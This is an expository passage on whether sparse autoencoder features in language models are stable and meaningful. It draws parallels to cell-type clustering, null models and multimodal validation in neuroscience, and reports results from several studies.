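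A latent counts as stable here if p, its chance of finding a match in another run, is at least 0.95, and as unstable if p is at most 0.05. About 52% of latents were stable and 10% were unstable. The average chance of a match was roughly 75%. This is well above the 42% for Pythia, but the matching rule was looser (it ignored the encoder) and the dictionary was half the size.

The stable and unstable latents responded to different kinds of text. Among the machine-written descriptions that predicted firing reasonably well, 39% of those for unstable latents contained the word "substring", compared with 11% for stable ones. The word "phrase" appeared in 4% of the descriptions for unstable latents and 32% for stable ones. Typical unstable latents fired on words beginning with "Tro" or containing "wr", while typical stable ones fired on reflexive pronouns or on phrases such as "no longer". Given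 only the descriptions, GPT-5 told the two groups apart with 88% accuracy.

To find out whether unstable latents matter, Gerasimov and colleagues switched off random sets of stable and unstable latents and compared the effects. Unstable latents fire less often (on 0.18% of tokens, against 0.44% for stable ones), so they switched off four unstable latents for every stable one to make the comparison fairer. Even so, removing the unstable latents barely changed the reconstruction, while removing the stable ones made it considerably worse. They found the same pattern when they put the reconstructions back into GPT-2 and measured how well it predicted the next token.

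This is good evidence that most of what an SAE captures about ordinary text is in its repeatable latents. It is less reassuring for someone looking for rare behaviour, because unstable latents tend to be rare, and a latent that matters a great deal on one input in a million would hardly affect an average over ordinary text.

With more training, the share of unstable latents fell at first but levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. It also varied widely between models and layers. With dictionaries of 65,536 latents, it was 2% at one layer of Gemma 2 2B and 47% at one layer of Pythia 160M, so a figure from one setting is a poor guide to another.

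The SAE's design also mattered. The table gives results from Gerasimov and colleagues for dictionaries of 16,384 latents on the same layer of GPT-2.

| SAE design | Latents active at once | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classic (penalty on strengths) | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86% | 62% | 5% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 10% |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold for each latent) | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3% |

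The classic design is by far the most repeatable here, but it reconstructs the activations worst. A researcher who chose an SAE only for its reconstruction would have ended up with one of the least stable dictionaries.

### The same subspace with different directions

When a latent fails to return, the network may still contain everything that the latent described. Suppose some of a network's activity lies in a four-dimensional subspace. One SAE covers it with four latents along the axes: (1,0,0,0), (0,1,0,0), (0,0,1,0) and (0,0,0,1). An SAE with another seed learns these directions instead:

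½(1, 1, 1, 1), ½(1, 1, −1, −1), ½(1, −1, 1, −1), ½(1, −1, −1, 1)

They also have length one and are mutually perpendicular. The cosine between any of them and any axis is 0.5 or −0.5, so at a threshold of 0.7 nothing matches and all eight latents count as unstable. Yet both sets span exactly the same subspace. (Since an SAE's strengths cannot be negative, each dictionary would also need the opposite directions to reach every point, but no cosine would then exceed 0.5 either.)

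Sometimes one dictionary is better because it is sparser. The activation (2,0,0,0) takes one latent in the first dictionary and four in the second, so training should favour the first if most activations lie along the axes. When activations are spread evenly over the subspace, neither dictionary is sparser, and the one that training finds depends on the starting weights. Activations could be spread this way when a concept has a curved representation that no single direction captures.

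Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2. They computed the effective rank of each group of latents, a measure of how many dimensions the latents' directions effectively span. For equal numbers of latents, the effective rank was 59–65% of the 768 available dimensions for the unstable ones and about 80% for the stable ones. The main directions of variation among one SAE's unstable latents also accounted for the unstable latents of other SAEs almost as well as for its own.

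They also built artificial data with 80 ordinary features and 20 features that shared a two-dimensional subspace. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly with every seed. The other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the SAEs still recovered the subspace well above chance.

The artificial data show that a crowded subspace is enough to cause instability. It is less certain that crowding is the main cause in GPT-2, as Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge. The subspace in GPT-2 is also very large. A random subspace with 60% of the dimensions would contain, on average, 60% of the squared length of any direction, so two unrelated sets of latents would overlap considerably. The close agreement between seeds is stronger evidence than the overlap itself, but sharing a subspace of 450 dimensions is a much weaker finding than sharing one of four.

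Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained TopK SAEs on Pythia 70M with three seeds and found that latents in crowded parts of a dictionary were more likely to return. They had expected the opposite, since an SAE could rotate crowded latents without much loss. They measured crowding as the average cosine between a latent and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Crowding alone predicted stability with an AUROC of 0.82, compared with 0.61 for how often a latent fires.

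Lim and colleagues compared when matched latents fire to test whether latents in crowded regions find matches only because many directions lie nearby. Across tokens, the activation strengths of a stable latent and its match had a median correlation of 0.90, while the second-best candidate in the other SAE had a correlation of 0.03 or less. Agreement was highest in the most crowded regions. The matches are therefore genuine, at least in the sense that both latents respond to the same text.

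This result rules out the simple reading that stable latents in dense regions were matched by chance. It does not refute the subspace account of unstable latents, because the test covers latents that had a match and the account concerns those that did not. A shared subspace also doesn't have to be crowded in the sense used here. In the four-dimensional example, the cosine between any two axes is zero, yet the whole set can rotate freely.

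Predicting which latents will return is also useful in practice, because few researchers have the resources to train 96 SAEs. Lim and colleagues used six statistics from a single run to make this prediction, and achieved an AUROC of 0.87. A predictor fitted on Pythia 70M worked almost as well on larger Pythia models, and scored 0.77 on GPT-2 after they rescaled the statistics. Someone still has to train several SAEs once to fit the predictor, and nobody has shown that it works on much larger models.

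### Attempts to make dictionaries stable

In 2025, Thomas Fel and colleagues proposed archetypal SAEs, which restrict each latent's direction to a weighted average of reference points taken from the data. They expected this to keep the directions from changing much between runs, and the learned dictionaries did agree closely. But the clustering step that produced the reference points gave the same result each time, and each latent started at one of these points, so every run began with the same set of directions.

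Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, separated the effect of the restriction from that of the shared starting point. On Pythia 160M, they measured the average distance between matched directions, where 0 means identical. The distance was 0.200 for ordinary SAEs and 0.170 for archetypal ones, but it fell to 0.112 when they removed the restriction and kept the shared starting point. On an image model, the same three figures were 0.433, 0.243 and 0.068. The restriction therefore made the dictionaries less alike, and the improvement over ordinary SAEs came entirely from the shared starting point.

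Brzozowski and Chung also gave the archetypal SAEs different starting directions and tracked the distance between runs during training. It fell from 0.88 to about 0.35 after 50 million tokens, while for ordinary SAEs it fell to about 0.17. They propose the word "stabilization" for runs moving from different starting points towards a common solution, to distinguish this from runs simply agreeing at the end. Their experiments covered one layer of a small language model and one class of images, so archetypal SAEs may do better elsewhere, but the original comparison could not have shown that.

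The cosine measure also exaggerated stability, because it compares directions from the origin, and activations often cluster far from the origin around a large shared average. The reference points for Pythia had an average cosine of 0.36 with one another, which fell to almost zero once Brzozowski and Chung subtracted the average activation. Any method that keeps its directions near the average activation will look stable for this reason alone.

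A more theoretical approach is to look for conditions under which all training runs must agree. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, call an SAE nearly identifiable if independent runs on unlimited data would give almost the same dictionary and almost the same strengths on each input, apart from the order and sign of the latents. The definition needs both parts because a stable dictionary does not guarantee stable strengths. For example, in a plane with latents along (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1)/√2, the point (2,1) equals both 2 × (1,0) + 1 × (0,1) and 1 × (1,0) + √2 × (1,1)/√2. Each sum uses two latents, so two encoders with the same dictionary could reconstruct the point perfectly but disagree about which latents are active.

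Nelson and colleagues prove that such dictionaries exist in general and then give a condition that excludes the problem. For any strengths z on the latents active in two randomly chosen inputs, taken together, the dictionary D must roughly preserve length:

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

When δ is small, latents that occur together are nearly perpendicular, so one cannot easily replace another. If reconstruction is also good and the latents occur in sufficiently varied combinations, separate runs must reach nearly the same solution.

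Their experiments show a large gap between the theorem and practice. They allowed negative strengths, added a penalty that encourages the condition, and replaced the simple encoder with one that refines its answer in several steps. On artificial data, the resulting SAEs agreed almost perfectly. On Pythia 160M, the full version had the lowest reconstruction error but was less stable than a standard TopK SAE. Allowing negative strengths, without the other two changes, gave the most stable result. Comparing only directions would have considerably overestimated the agreement between the standard TopK SAEs. Their matched directions had an average cosine of 0.81, but only about 40% of the latents active in either SAE on a given input were active in both.

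The encoder may be part of the problem. It has to guess all the strengths in one step, and training then adjusts the dictionary to fit those guesses. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, removed the learned encoder and instead solved a small optimisation problem for each activation h, with strengths z that cannot be negative:

minimise ½‖h − Dz − b‖² + λ Σ z

They then recomputed the strengths of the selected latents without the penalty, which makes them too small, and updated the dictionary. Another penalty kept latents that fire together from becoming near-duplicates.

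In 16 artificial settings, this method recovered the true features almost perfectly, including in settings where standard SAEs failed. On two language models and two image models, its matched directions had an average cosine of 0.84 across seeds. That is 18% above the average of six SAE designs, but only 2% above the best of them. For strengths, the gain over the best competitor was larger, at 13%. The method takes more resources to train, and Choi and colleagues tested it only on small models.

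A stability score can mislead because repeating a few easy directions many times raises it without adding anything to the dictionary. In one of their checks, on Pythia 160M, the version without the penalty on similar latents had a higher average cosine than the full method (0.84 compared with 0.81), but 3,191 of its 12,288 latents were duplicates.

Gerasimov and colleagues used a method closer to co-clustering. They pooled the latents from several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and initialized a new SAE with the latents that reappeared most often. After brief training, the new SAE reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary one and had far fewer unstable latents. Some latents drifted towards less repeatable directions during that training, which suggests that those directions help with reconstruction.

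### Stable artefacts and unstable features

Repeating an analysis exposes only errors that vary between repeats, so a result can be perfectly repeatable for reasons unrelated to its subject. Principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the directions of greatest variance, returns the same directions each time it runs on the same data, but few researchers would call each direction a feature of the network. The archetypal SAEs shared a starting point, so comparing them could not reveal how it influenced the results. Similarly, if a dissociation procedure destroys the same fragile neurons each time, those neurons will be missing from every resulting taxonomy.

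The headline figures for SAEs may overstate how often the same features would return under fresh data. Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues each gave all their SAEs the same data in the same order, which Lim and colleagues expect makes the dictionaries easier to match. If the SAEs are all biased toward sparse descriptions, they may also agree on a single feature for "blue square" where the network represents blue and square separately. A separate test, using controls such as networks with random weights, is needed to tell whether a method would find equally stable units where no structure exists.

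Nor does instability prove that a unit is unreal. The clearest cases come from the artificial data, where the researchers put the features in themselves. The 20 features that Gerasimov and colleagues confined to a plane were as real as the other 80, but mostly failed to return. In the harder settings of Choi and colleagues, standard SAEs missed most of the true features and disagreed with one another, while a better method found nearly all the true features. In cell data, real types can fail to return because they are rare. If a dataset contains only five cells of some type, a random 80% sample will include all five only about a third of the time, and a clustering algorithm may overlook the type in many of the other runs.

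Stability is still informative. Across Choi and colleagues' artificial settings, agreement between seeds correlated strongly with recovery of the true features (0.90 for directions and 0.99 for strengths). If a latent returns after changes to the seed, the data and the SAE's design, there are fewer ways the method alone could explain it. Barez and colleagues advise researchers to report stability alongside reconstruction error and to present an SAE's latents as one valid approximate decomposition. They add that researchers comparing SAE designs rarely check whether the differences are larger than those between seeds of the same design.

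The stability a researcher needs also depends on the claim. Finding the same subspace again is enough to support the claim that a network keeps information about spelling in some region of its activation space. A researcher who claims that the network has a separate unit for words that begin with "Tro" should find the same direction again, and it should be active on the same inputs.

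## What clustering finds where there are no types

Clustering algorithms divide data into clusters whether or not the data contain groups. Suppose a gene's expression is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across a large population of cells. An algorithm set to find four equal clusters will cut the range at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. Values spread evenly over an interval of length L have a variance of L²/12, so the variance is 1/12 overall but only (1/4)²/12 = 1/192 within each cluster. The clusters leave 1/16 of the variance unexplained, so a researcher could truthfully report that four "types" explain 94% of the variance in data that have no types. In general, k equal clusters explain 1 − 1/k² of the variance, which reaches 99% with ten clusters.

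These clusters would also look stable, because clustering another large sample of the same cells would give almost the same cuts. Interpreting the 94% requires a null comparison, which means running the same method on data or a model known to lack the structure sought. Evenly spread data score 94% here, so four real types would have to score higher. Choosing the null is harder with real data, because the comparison cannot test any property that the null shares with the data.

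### Testing clusters on the data that produced them

Researchers often support a new cluster by listing genes whose expression differs between it and its neighbours. If the same measurements defined the clusters, this test is circular, and statisticians call it double dipping. Suppose 200 cells all express a gene at the same true level, and the measured values differ only through noise that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Splitting the cells at the median gives two groups of 100 with averages of about 0.80 and −0.80, each with a standard deviation of 0.60. A standard t-test then gives

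t = 1.60 / (0.60 × √(1/100 + 1/100)) ≈ 19

for a p-value below 10⁻⁴⁰. The test assumes that someone grouped the cells without looking at the gene, but here the gene determined the groups.

Real algorithms use many genes at once, which weakens the effect for each gene, but the p-values are still too small. The p-values used to compute the score S in the mouse taxonomies have this problem because they compare clusters found in the same cells. The p-value in this example would give a gene the maximum contribution of 20. The taxonomies also require a more than twofold difference, which noise alone rarely produces in well-measured genes. S is therefore a reasonable rule for how different two clusters must be, but it does not give the probability that a split is false.

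Holding back some of the cells does not solve the problem, because the researcher still has to assign those cells to clusters by their expression, which makes the test circular again. In 2022, Anna Neufeld and colleagues proposed splitting the counts instead. Their method randomly assigns each RNA molecule counted in a cell to one of two datasets, then finds clusters in the first and tests for differences in the second. If the counts follow a Poisson distribution, the usual model for randomly sampled molecules, the noise in the two datasets is independent.

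This makes the test of gene differences valid, but a difference in averages is weak evidence for separate types. In the opening example, cells above 0.5 express more of the gene than cells below 0.5, so the difference would pass a valid test, even though a cut at 0.4 would have worked just as well.

### Asking whether one population is enough

*Significance analysis for clustering with single-cell RNA-sequencing data* (Isabella Grabski, Kelly Street and Rafael Irizarry, 2023) used a more relevant null hypothesis, that all the cells on both sides of a split come from one population. The method builds a tree by repeatedly joining the most similar groups of cells, then starts at the top and scores how well the first two branches separate.

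Next, the method fits a model of a single population to all the cells in both branches. The model includes variation in expression between cells, correlated expression between genes, and the noise of counting molecules. The method simulates many datasets from this model, splits each in two with the same algorithm, and scores those splits too. Because the algorithm also chose the best split in each simulated dataset, double dipping affects the real and simulated scores equally. If the real split does not score clearly better than the simulated ones, the method merges the branches and stops. Otherwise, it tests the splits inside each branch.

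A large tree offers many chances for a false positive, so the threshold becomes stricter further down:

α_j = α (n_j − 1) / (N − 1)

N is the total number of cells, n_j is the number of cells below the split, and α is the error rate allowed for the whole tree. With 10,000 cells and an α of 0.05, a split among 1,000 cells needs a p-value below about 0.005.

Grabski and colleagues also adapted the test to clusters from other algorithms and applied their approach to two published atlases, of the human lung and the mouse cerebellar cortex. In several cases the published clusters separated no better than expected from a single population, so the method merged them. It kept apart cell types that laboratory experiments had confirmed.

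A merger can also mean that the sample was too small to reveal a real difference. A significant split rules out only a single population of the kind the model describes. The model assumes roughly bell-shaped variation between cells (on a logarithmic scale), so cells spread evenly along a gradient might not fit it and could be split into two types.

### Rotating maps of the cortex

Brain maps need a different null model because neighbouring locations tend to have similar values. Two smooth maps can correlate strongly by chance if a region of high values in one overlaps a region of high values in the other. Suppose two maps correlate at 0.3 across 400 parcels. If the parcels were independent, a correlation this strong would arise by chance about one time in a billion. If the maps are so smooth that the 400 parcels carry only as much information as 20 independent ones, it would arise about one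 time in five.

Aaron Alexander-Bloch and colleagues described a solution in 2018, now known as the spin test. Software inflates the folded surface of each hemisphere into a sphere. The researcher then rotates one map by a random amount, which keeps its smoothness but breaks its alignment with the other map. The researcher reads off the new value at each location and correlates the two maps. After perhaps a thousand rotations, the p-value is the share of rotations that gave a correlation at least as strong as that between the unrotated maps.

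Part of each hemisphere's inner face has no cortex, and rotating a map moves this gap over areas that have cortex, so the researcher has to discard or fill in some values. Ross Markello and Bratislav Misic compared several null models for brain maps in 2021. Models that ignored smoothness gave far too many false positives. Those that preserved it, including rotations, gave fewer but still too many.

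Researchers can rotate a whole parcellation in the same way. They often judge its quality by homogeneity, which is how similar the connectivity profiles are inside each parcel. In 2016, Evan Gordon and colleagues showed that their parcels were more homogeneous than the same parcels rotated to random positions. The comparison is fair because rotation preserves the number, sizes and shapes of the parcels.

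Without such a control, a high homogeneity score means little, because any small, compact parcel will be fairly homogeneous where a property varies smoothly. If a property increases steadily from one edge of a square sheet to the other, a grid of 100 square parcels divides its range into ten steps and explains 99% of the variance, even though the sheet has no borders within it. In a large 2018 comparison of methods by Salim Arslan and colleagues, random parcellations did surprisingly well on homogeneity, even against established anatomical atlases.

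### SAEs on networks with random weights

Unlike neuroscientists, interpretability researchers can replace everything a network has learned with random numbers as a control. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on several randomised versions of each. One version was the model before training. In two others, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, in one case everywhere and in the other everywhere except the embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the input and output. They also ran a control in which they kept the trained model but replaced each token's input embedding with random noise, so that the same token had a different vector each time it appeared.

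For each SAE, a language model wrote descriptions of 100 latents. It was then given passages with certain tokens marked and judged, from the description alone, whether the latent fired on those tokens. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised networks overlapped, while those for the noise control were near chance. The gap between trained and randomised networks was wider in the smallest models. Heap and colleagues note that Bricken and colleagues also found clearly higher scores for a trained one-layer model than for a random one.

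A random network can produce latents that are easy to describe because it processes each word consistently. Suppose the input is a sparse sum of directions, x = Dz, where z is mostly zeros. Multiplying by a random weight matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, which has the same coefficients z but different directions. An SAE can therefore find structure that came from the text and passed through the random weights. Heap and colleagues also found that small random networks can make their inputs look sparser, but left open which effect matters more in transformers.

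The latents themselves differed more than the scores did. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens, using the entropy

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of the latent's total activation that falls on token i, in the passages that activate it most. A latent that fires on one token has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on ten has an entropy of about 2.3. Entropy rose with depth in the trained models but stayed low in the randomised ones. Typical latents in the random networks fired on "papers" or "small", or on the letters "lat" in "latimes", "superlativeness" and the surname Dovlatov.

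Such latents are easy to describe, which partly explains the high scores. According to a reply in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, several interpretability researchers similarly considered the results valid but thought some of them came from how the pipeline writes and scores descriptions. The first version of the study was titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, while the current title is a criticism of the metrics.

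The results from random networks show that a high average description score is not enough to conclude that latents reflect learned computation. Particular latents in a trained network still might. Heap and colleagues found that some latents in the trained 6.9-billion-parameter model fired on many different tokens and still matched their descriptions well, a combination they found only after training. The description of a "papers" latent in a random network is also correct, because the network's activations record which word it is reading, but it describes the input rather than anything training added.

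At least one other measurement separates trained from random networks better. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looked for features in a model's raw dimensions, without SAEs. On three models, the average score was 0.76 to 0.84 with trained weights and 0.60 to 0.68 with random ones. Two of the random models had no features above the 0.75 cutoff out of 175 candidates, and the third had 11.

### SAEs with random parts

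Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the network trained and randomised parts of the SAE. They started with artificial data built from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When all features were equally common, one popular design, BatchTopK, explained about 67% of the variance, but only 3 of the 3,200 features matched a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. A TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the features. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK then recovered 43% of the features and the other three designs recovered 7–9%, chiefly the most common ones. An SAE can therefore reconstruct its input fairly well from largely wrong units, much as the four clusters explained 94% of the variance.

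The true features in real activations are unknown, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with three baselines. The frozen-decoder baseline keeps the decoder's random starting directions and trains only the encoder. The frozen-encoder baseline keeps the random weights that determine which inputs excite each latent, and trains the thresholds and the decoder. The soft-frozen-decoder baseline lets the decoder's directions change, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

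The table gives their results for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents on one layer of Gemma 2 2B. Probing measures how accurately one or five latents predict a concept such as the sentiment of a text, where guessing scores 0.5. Editing measures whether changing latents can make the model place Paris in Japan without altering other facts, such as the language people speak in Paris.

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
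|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Descriptions of the soft-frozen latents were also almost as accurate as those for the trained SAE (0.88 compared with 0.90). But no baseline matches the trained SAE on every metric, and the best baseline differs from metric to metric, so Korznikov and colleagues' conclusion that the baselines match trained SAEs is too strong. Across all their models and layers, trained SAEs were significantly better in 30 of 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 for probing with one latent and 20 of 30 for editing. Still, the margins are small for metrics meant to show that features are meaningful. When probing with one latent, the frozen decoder achieved 87% of the trained SAE's improvement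 over guessing.

The soft-frozen baseline is also less random than it sounds. Let w be a latent's starting direction and f a feature perpendicular to it. The direction 0.8w + 0.6f satisfies the constraint and has a cosine of 0.6 with f, so the latent can still learn a good deal about the feature. Korznikov and colleagues partly addressed this by raising the required cosine with w to 0.95, which limits the cosine with f to about 0.31. The score for probing with one latent fell only from 0.66 to 0.64, and the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68. Even with a fully frozen decoder, the encoder learns from a trained network's activations, so this baseline's success does not show that its latents are meaningless. Korznikov and colleagues present the results as a criticism of current evaluation methods, not as a verdict on SAEs.

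Small margins are also hard to measure. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin audited SAEBench, the standard set of SAE metrics, partly by re-evaluating the same SAE with different seeds. He concluded that researchers should stop using two of the metrics at their usual settings, and that the others are noisier than the field assumes.

The result can also depend on how random the baseline is. Noël (2026), in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, switched off single latents in Gemma 2 2B and measured how much the next-token predictions changed, relative to the size of the intervention. Latents in a trained dictionary had 2.10 times the effect of latents in an untrained one, but only 1.19 times the effect of soft-frozen ones. In more closely matched comparisons, the ratio was 1.11 when the required cosine was 0.8, which is compatible with no advantage, and 1.36 when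 it was 0.9. Dividing by the size of the intervention can also reverse the result. In a separate comparison with a random dictionary, the rarest trained latents had 0.68 times the effect of the random ones before this correction and 1.69 times after it.

Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, used a test that separates trained SAEs from controls much more sharply. Li matched latents between SAEs trained with different seeds on two image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. He switched off each latent and its match separately, and compared the resulting changes in the model's output, δ and δ′:

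ε = Σ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ‖δ‖²

A pair passed if ε was at most 0.25. Depending on the model, layer and dictionary size, 12% to 70% of matched pairs passed. When the second SAE had random directions, none of the 3,200 pairs passed in any setting.

That zero is weaker evidence than it seems, because random directions almost never lie close to trained ones. A stricter control used SAEs trained on Gaussian noise with the same variances and correlations as the real activations. Although these SAEs learned their directions, Li found only one passing pair out of 5,120 across two settings. Shared effects therefore depend on structure in the activations beyond simple correlations. Li did not run the test on image models with random weights, so some of that structure could come from the images rather than from what the models learned.

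## Whether different measurements draw the same boundaries

A classification can be stable and beat a null comparison but still reflect a peculiarity of one kind of measurement. Groups of neurons defined by gene expression, for example, might have little to do with the neurons' firing or shape. Researchers can check this by examining the same neurons with a second kind of measurement, or modality, and comparing the boundaries.

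### What makes two measurements independent

Suppose an analysis of gene expression finds a boundary between two groups of cells 80% of the time if a real boundary exists, and 20% of the time if none does. Finding one multiplies the odds that it is real by 0.8/0.2, or 4. If recordings of the cells' firing have the same error rates, err independently of the gene analysis, and also show the boundary, the odds rise by another factor of 4, for a total factor of 16. Running the gene analysis again may add nothing, because if it makes the same mistakes each time, two false positives are as likely as one and the odds still rise only fourfold.

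The second factor of 4 depends on the errors being unrelated. Write A for "gene expression shows a boundary" and B for "firing shows a boundary". If no boundary exists, a false result from one measurement must not make a false result from the other more likely:

P(B | A, no boundary) = P(B | no boundary)

Two measurements are not independent evidence for a boundary if the same cause distorts both. For instance, cells damaged during preparation might express stress genes and also fire abnormally. The measurements are also not independent if the researcher uses the first result to produce the second. But the properties they measure can be related. A cell's genes help determine how it fires, and if types are real, this connection should make the measurements agree. Realists, who think that some types exist whether or not anyone classifies them, rely heavily on such agreement.

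Being able to predict one measurement from another also doesn't show that the two agree on a boundary. Suppose cells are spread evenly along a line from 0 to 1 by gene expression, and an algorithm splits them into two clusters at 0.5. Suppose also that each cell's firing measure equals its position on the line plus a random error spread evenly between −0.1 and 0.1. Splitting the cells by firing at 0.5 would then put 95% of them in the same cluster as gene expression did, although neither measurement contains a boundary.

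### Genes, firing and shape in the same neuron

Patch-seq measures gene expression, firing and shape in a single cell. A researcher seals the tip of a fine glass pipette against a neuron in a slice of living brain tissue, injects pulses of current and records how the neuron responds. Meanwhile, a tracer called biocytin spreads from the pipette into the cell's branches. The researcher then draws the cell's contents into the pipette and sequences the RNA. Staining the slice afterwards makes the biocytin visible, which allows the researcher to trace the neuron's shape.

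Scala, Kobak and colleagues (2020), in *Phenotypic variation of transcriptomic cell types in mouse motor cortex*, recorded from more than 2,000 neurons. After quality checks, they could assign 1,227 neurons to transcriptomic types, and they reconstructed the shapes of 646. A parallel study had already defined the types from the gene expression of other cells. Firing and shape had no part in defining the types, so comparing them with the types is a fair test.

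Different measurements mostly agree on the broad families of neurons. Scala and colleagues classified each neuron by the families of the ten neurons that fired most like it. This usually correctly identified the main inhibitory families, such as Pvalb cells, which fire fast, and Sst cells, which rebound strongly after an inhibiting current. Shape and firing together separated the families better than either did alone. The main exception was a pair of excitatory families that send their fibres to different places but whose firing overlapped heavily, both at room temperature and in follow-up recordings at 34 °C.

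Within families, the fine types rarely formed separate groups in firing or shape. But types with similar gene expression tended to fire similarly. Across 200 pairs of types from the same family, distance in gene expression correlated at 0.60 with distance in firing. The measurements therefore largely placed the same types near each other, but often showed no clear border between them.

Firing also varied widely within some types. Many Sst-Pvalb-Calb2 cells fired like Pvalb cells, although their gene expression placed them in the Sst family. The cells with the highest firing rates were mostly in one part of the type's range of gene expression, so the variation was not just recording noise. Scala and colleagues liken the tree of cortical types to a banana tree, which has a few large leaves, rather than an olive tree, which has many small ones.

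Earlier work on inhibitory neurons in the mouse visual cortex had found 60 types from gene expression but only 26 from firing and shape. In *Integrated Morphoelectric and Transcriptomic Classification of Cortical GABAergic Cells*, Gouwens, Sorensen and colleagues (2020) recorded from 4,270 of these neurons, reconstructed the shapes of 517, and assigned each neuron to a type in the taxonomy of Tasic and colleagues.

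They then trained classifiers to predict a neuron's place in that taxonomy from its other properties. Firing predicted a neuron's broad subclass (one of five) with more than 90% accuracy. For the fine types, accuracy was about 61% from firing, 40% from shape and 62% from both together. The combined classifier covered 38 types, so random guessing would have been right about 3% of the time. Fine types do carry information about firing and shape, but a neuron's firing and shape often fit a neighbouring type as well as its own.

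Some of the shortfall comes from errors in the labels. RNA from neighbouring cells can contaminate a Patch-seq sample, and the sequencing misses some of the genes a cell expresses. When Gouwens and colleagues assigned types by a second method, the two methods agreed for only 79% of the neurons whose assignments they trusted most. They also used a limited set of current pulses and had few reconstructions, so other recordings might reveal further differences.

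To find groups that all three modalities support, they clustered the 517 reconstructed neurons by firing and shape alone. Each neuron then had two labels, one from this clustering and one from gene expression. They linked two combinations of labels when neurons with one could easily have received a label from the other, then searched the resulting network for tightly linked groups, which gave 28 "met-types", named for morphology, electrophysiology and transcriptomics.

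Most met-types combined several transcriptomic types, as one would expect if gene expression simply divided the same groups more finely. But the transcriptomic type Sst-Calb2-Pdlim5 mostly split between two met-types, one in the upper layers of the cortex and one in layer 5. Firing and shape predicted met-types with about 78% accuracy, but this is not independent confirmation, because both had helped to define the met-types. Prediction was also easier because there were fewer met-types than transcriptomic types, as Gouwens and colleagues point out.

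The modalities can also vary together along a gradient. In one large met-type, cells at one end of the range had low expression of the gene *Npy* and wide axons, while those at the other end had high expression, rounder axons and a consistent delay before their first spike. Dividing this range would produce groups that differ in all three modalities, but the boundary could go almost anywhere.

Gouwens and colleagues conclude that types defined by gene expression alone need validation from other modalities, because without it the threshold for splitting a continuous range can be arbitrary. This applies to the threshold of 150 in the mouse taxonomies. Adding modalities might also change the boundaries. Gouwens and colleagues cite one study in which the distant targets of neurons in the visual cortex varied with differences in gene expression within types rather than with the types themselves.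 The spacing of neurons in the tissue provides another check.

### Combining several kinds of brain scan

In *A multi-modal parcellation of human cerebral cortex*, Glasser, Coalson and colleagues (2016) used agreement between measurements to draw the borders of the Human Connectome Project's map of the cortex. They averaged scans from 210 healthy young adults. The map has 180 areas per hemisphere, of which 83 had been reported in earlier studies of tissue under the microscope and 97 were new.

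*A Domain-General Cognitive Core Defined in Multimodally Parcellated Human Cortex* describes how Glasser and colleagues mapped the cortex using four measures: its thickness, myelin content, connectivity at rest and activity during tasks. They computed how steeply each measure changed from place to place, and marked a likely border where the lines of steepest change for different measures overlapped. They drew the first version of the borders by hand, refined it with an algorithm, and had neuroanatomists review the areas and compare them with earlier maps.

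The four measures are not fully independent, because connectivity and task activity both come from functional imaging, and distortions in those scans can affect both. The 83 known areas are also weaker evidence than a blind rediscovery would be, because of the comparison with earlier maps. Still, a classifier trained on the four measures detected 96.6% of the areas in people who were not in its training data, so the map does capture something that recurs between people.

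Requiring measurements to agree also means missing more real boundaries. With the error rates in the earlier example, accepting only boundaries that both measurements show would cut false positives from 20% to 4%, but also the share of real boundaries found from 80% to 64%. A map that requires both brain function and anatomy to change will miss a border where only function changes.

Zhi, King and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating brain parcellations using the distance‐controlled boundary coefficient*, tested how well existing maps predict functional borders. Parcels look uniform partly because they are compact: in one random parcellation, two locations in the same parcel were on average 14.5 mm apart, compared with 25.5 mm for two locations in adjacent parcels. Zhi and colleagues therefore compared only pairs separated by the same distance:

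DCBC = Σᵢ wᵢ (r_within,i − r_between,i)

Here r_within,i is the average correlation between the functional profiles of two locations in the same parcel whose distance apart falls in range i, and r_between,i is the same average for two locations on opposite sides of a border. The weights wᵢ are larger for distance ranges with many pairs of both kinds. A random parcellation scores zero on average, regardless of how many parcels it has.

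One study tested brain maps against functional profiles from 24 people, each scanned for about 5.3 hours during a large set of motor, mental and social tasks. Common anatomical maps, which follow the folds of the cortex, did no better than chance. Maps based on connectivity at rest did well, in some cases as well as a map derived from the test data. Maps that combined functional and anatomical measures did substantially worse than purely functional ones.

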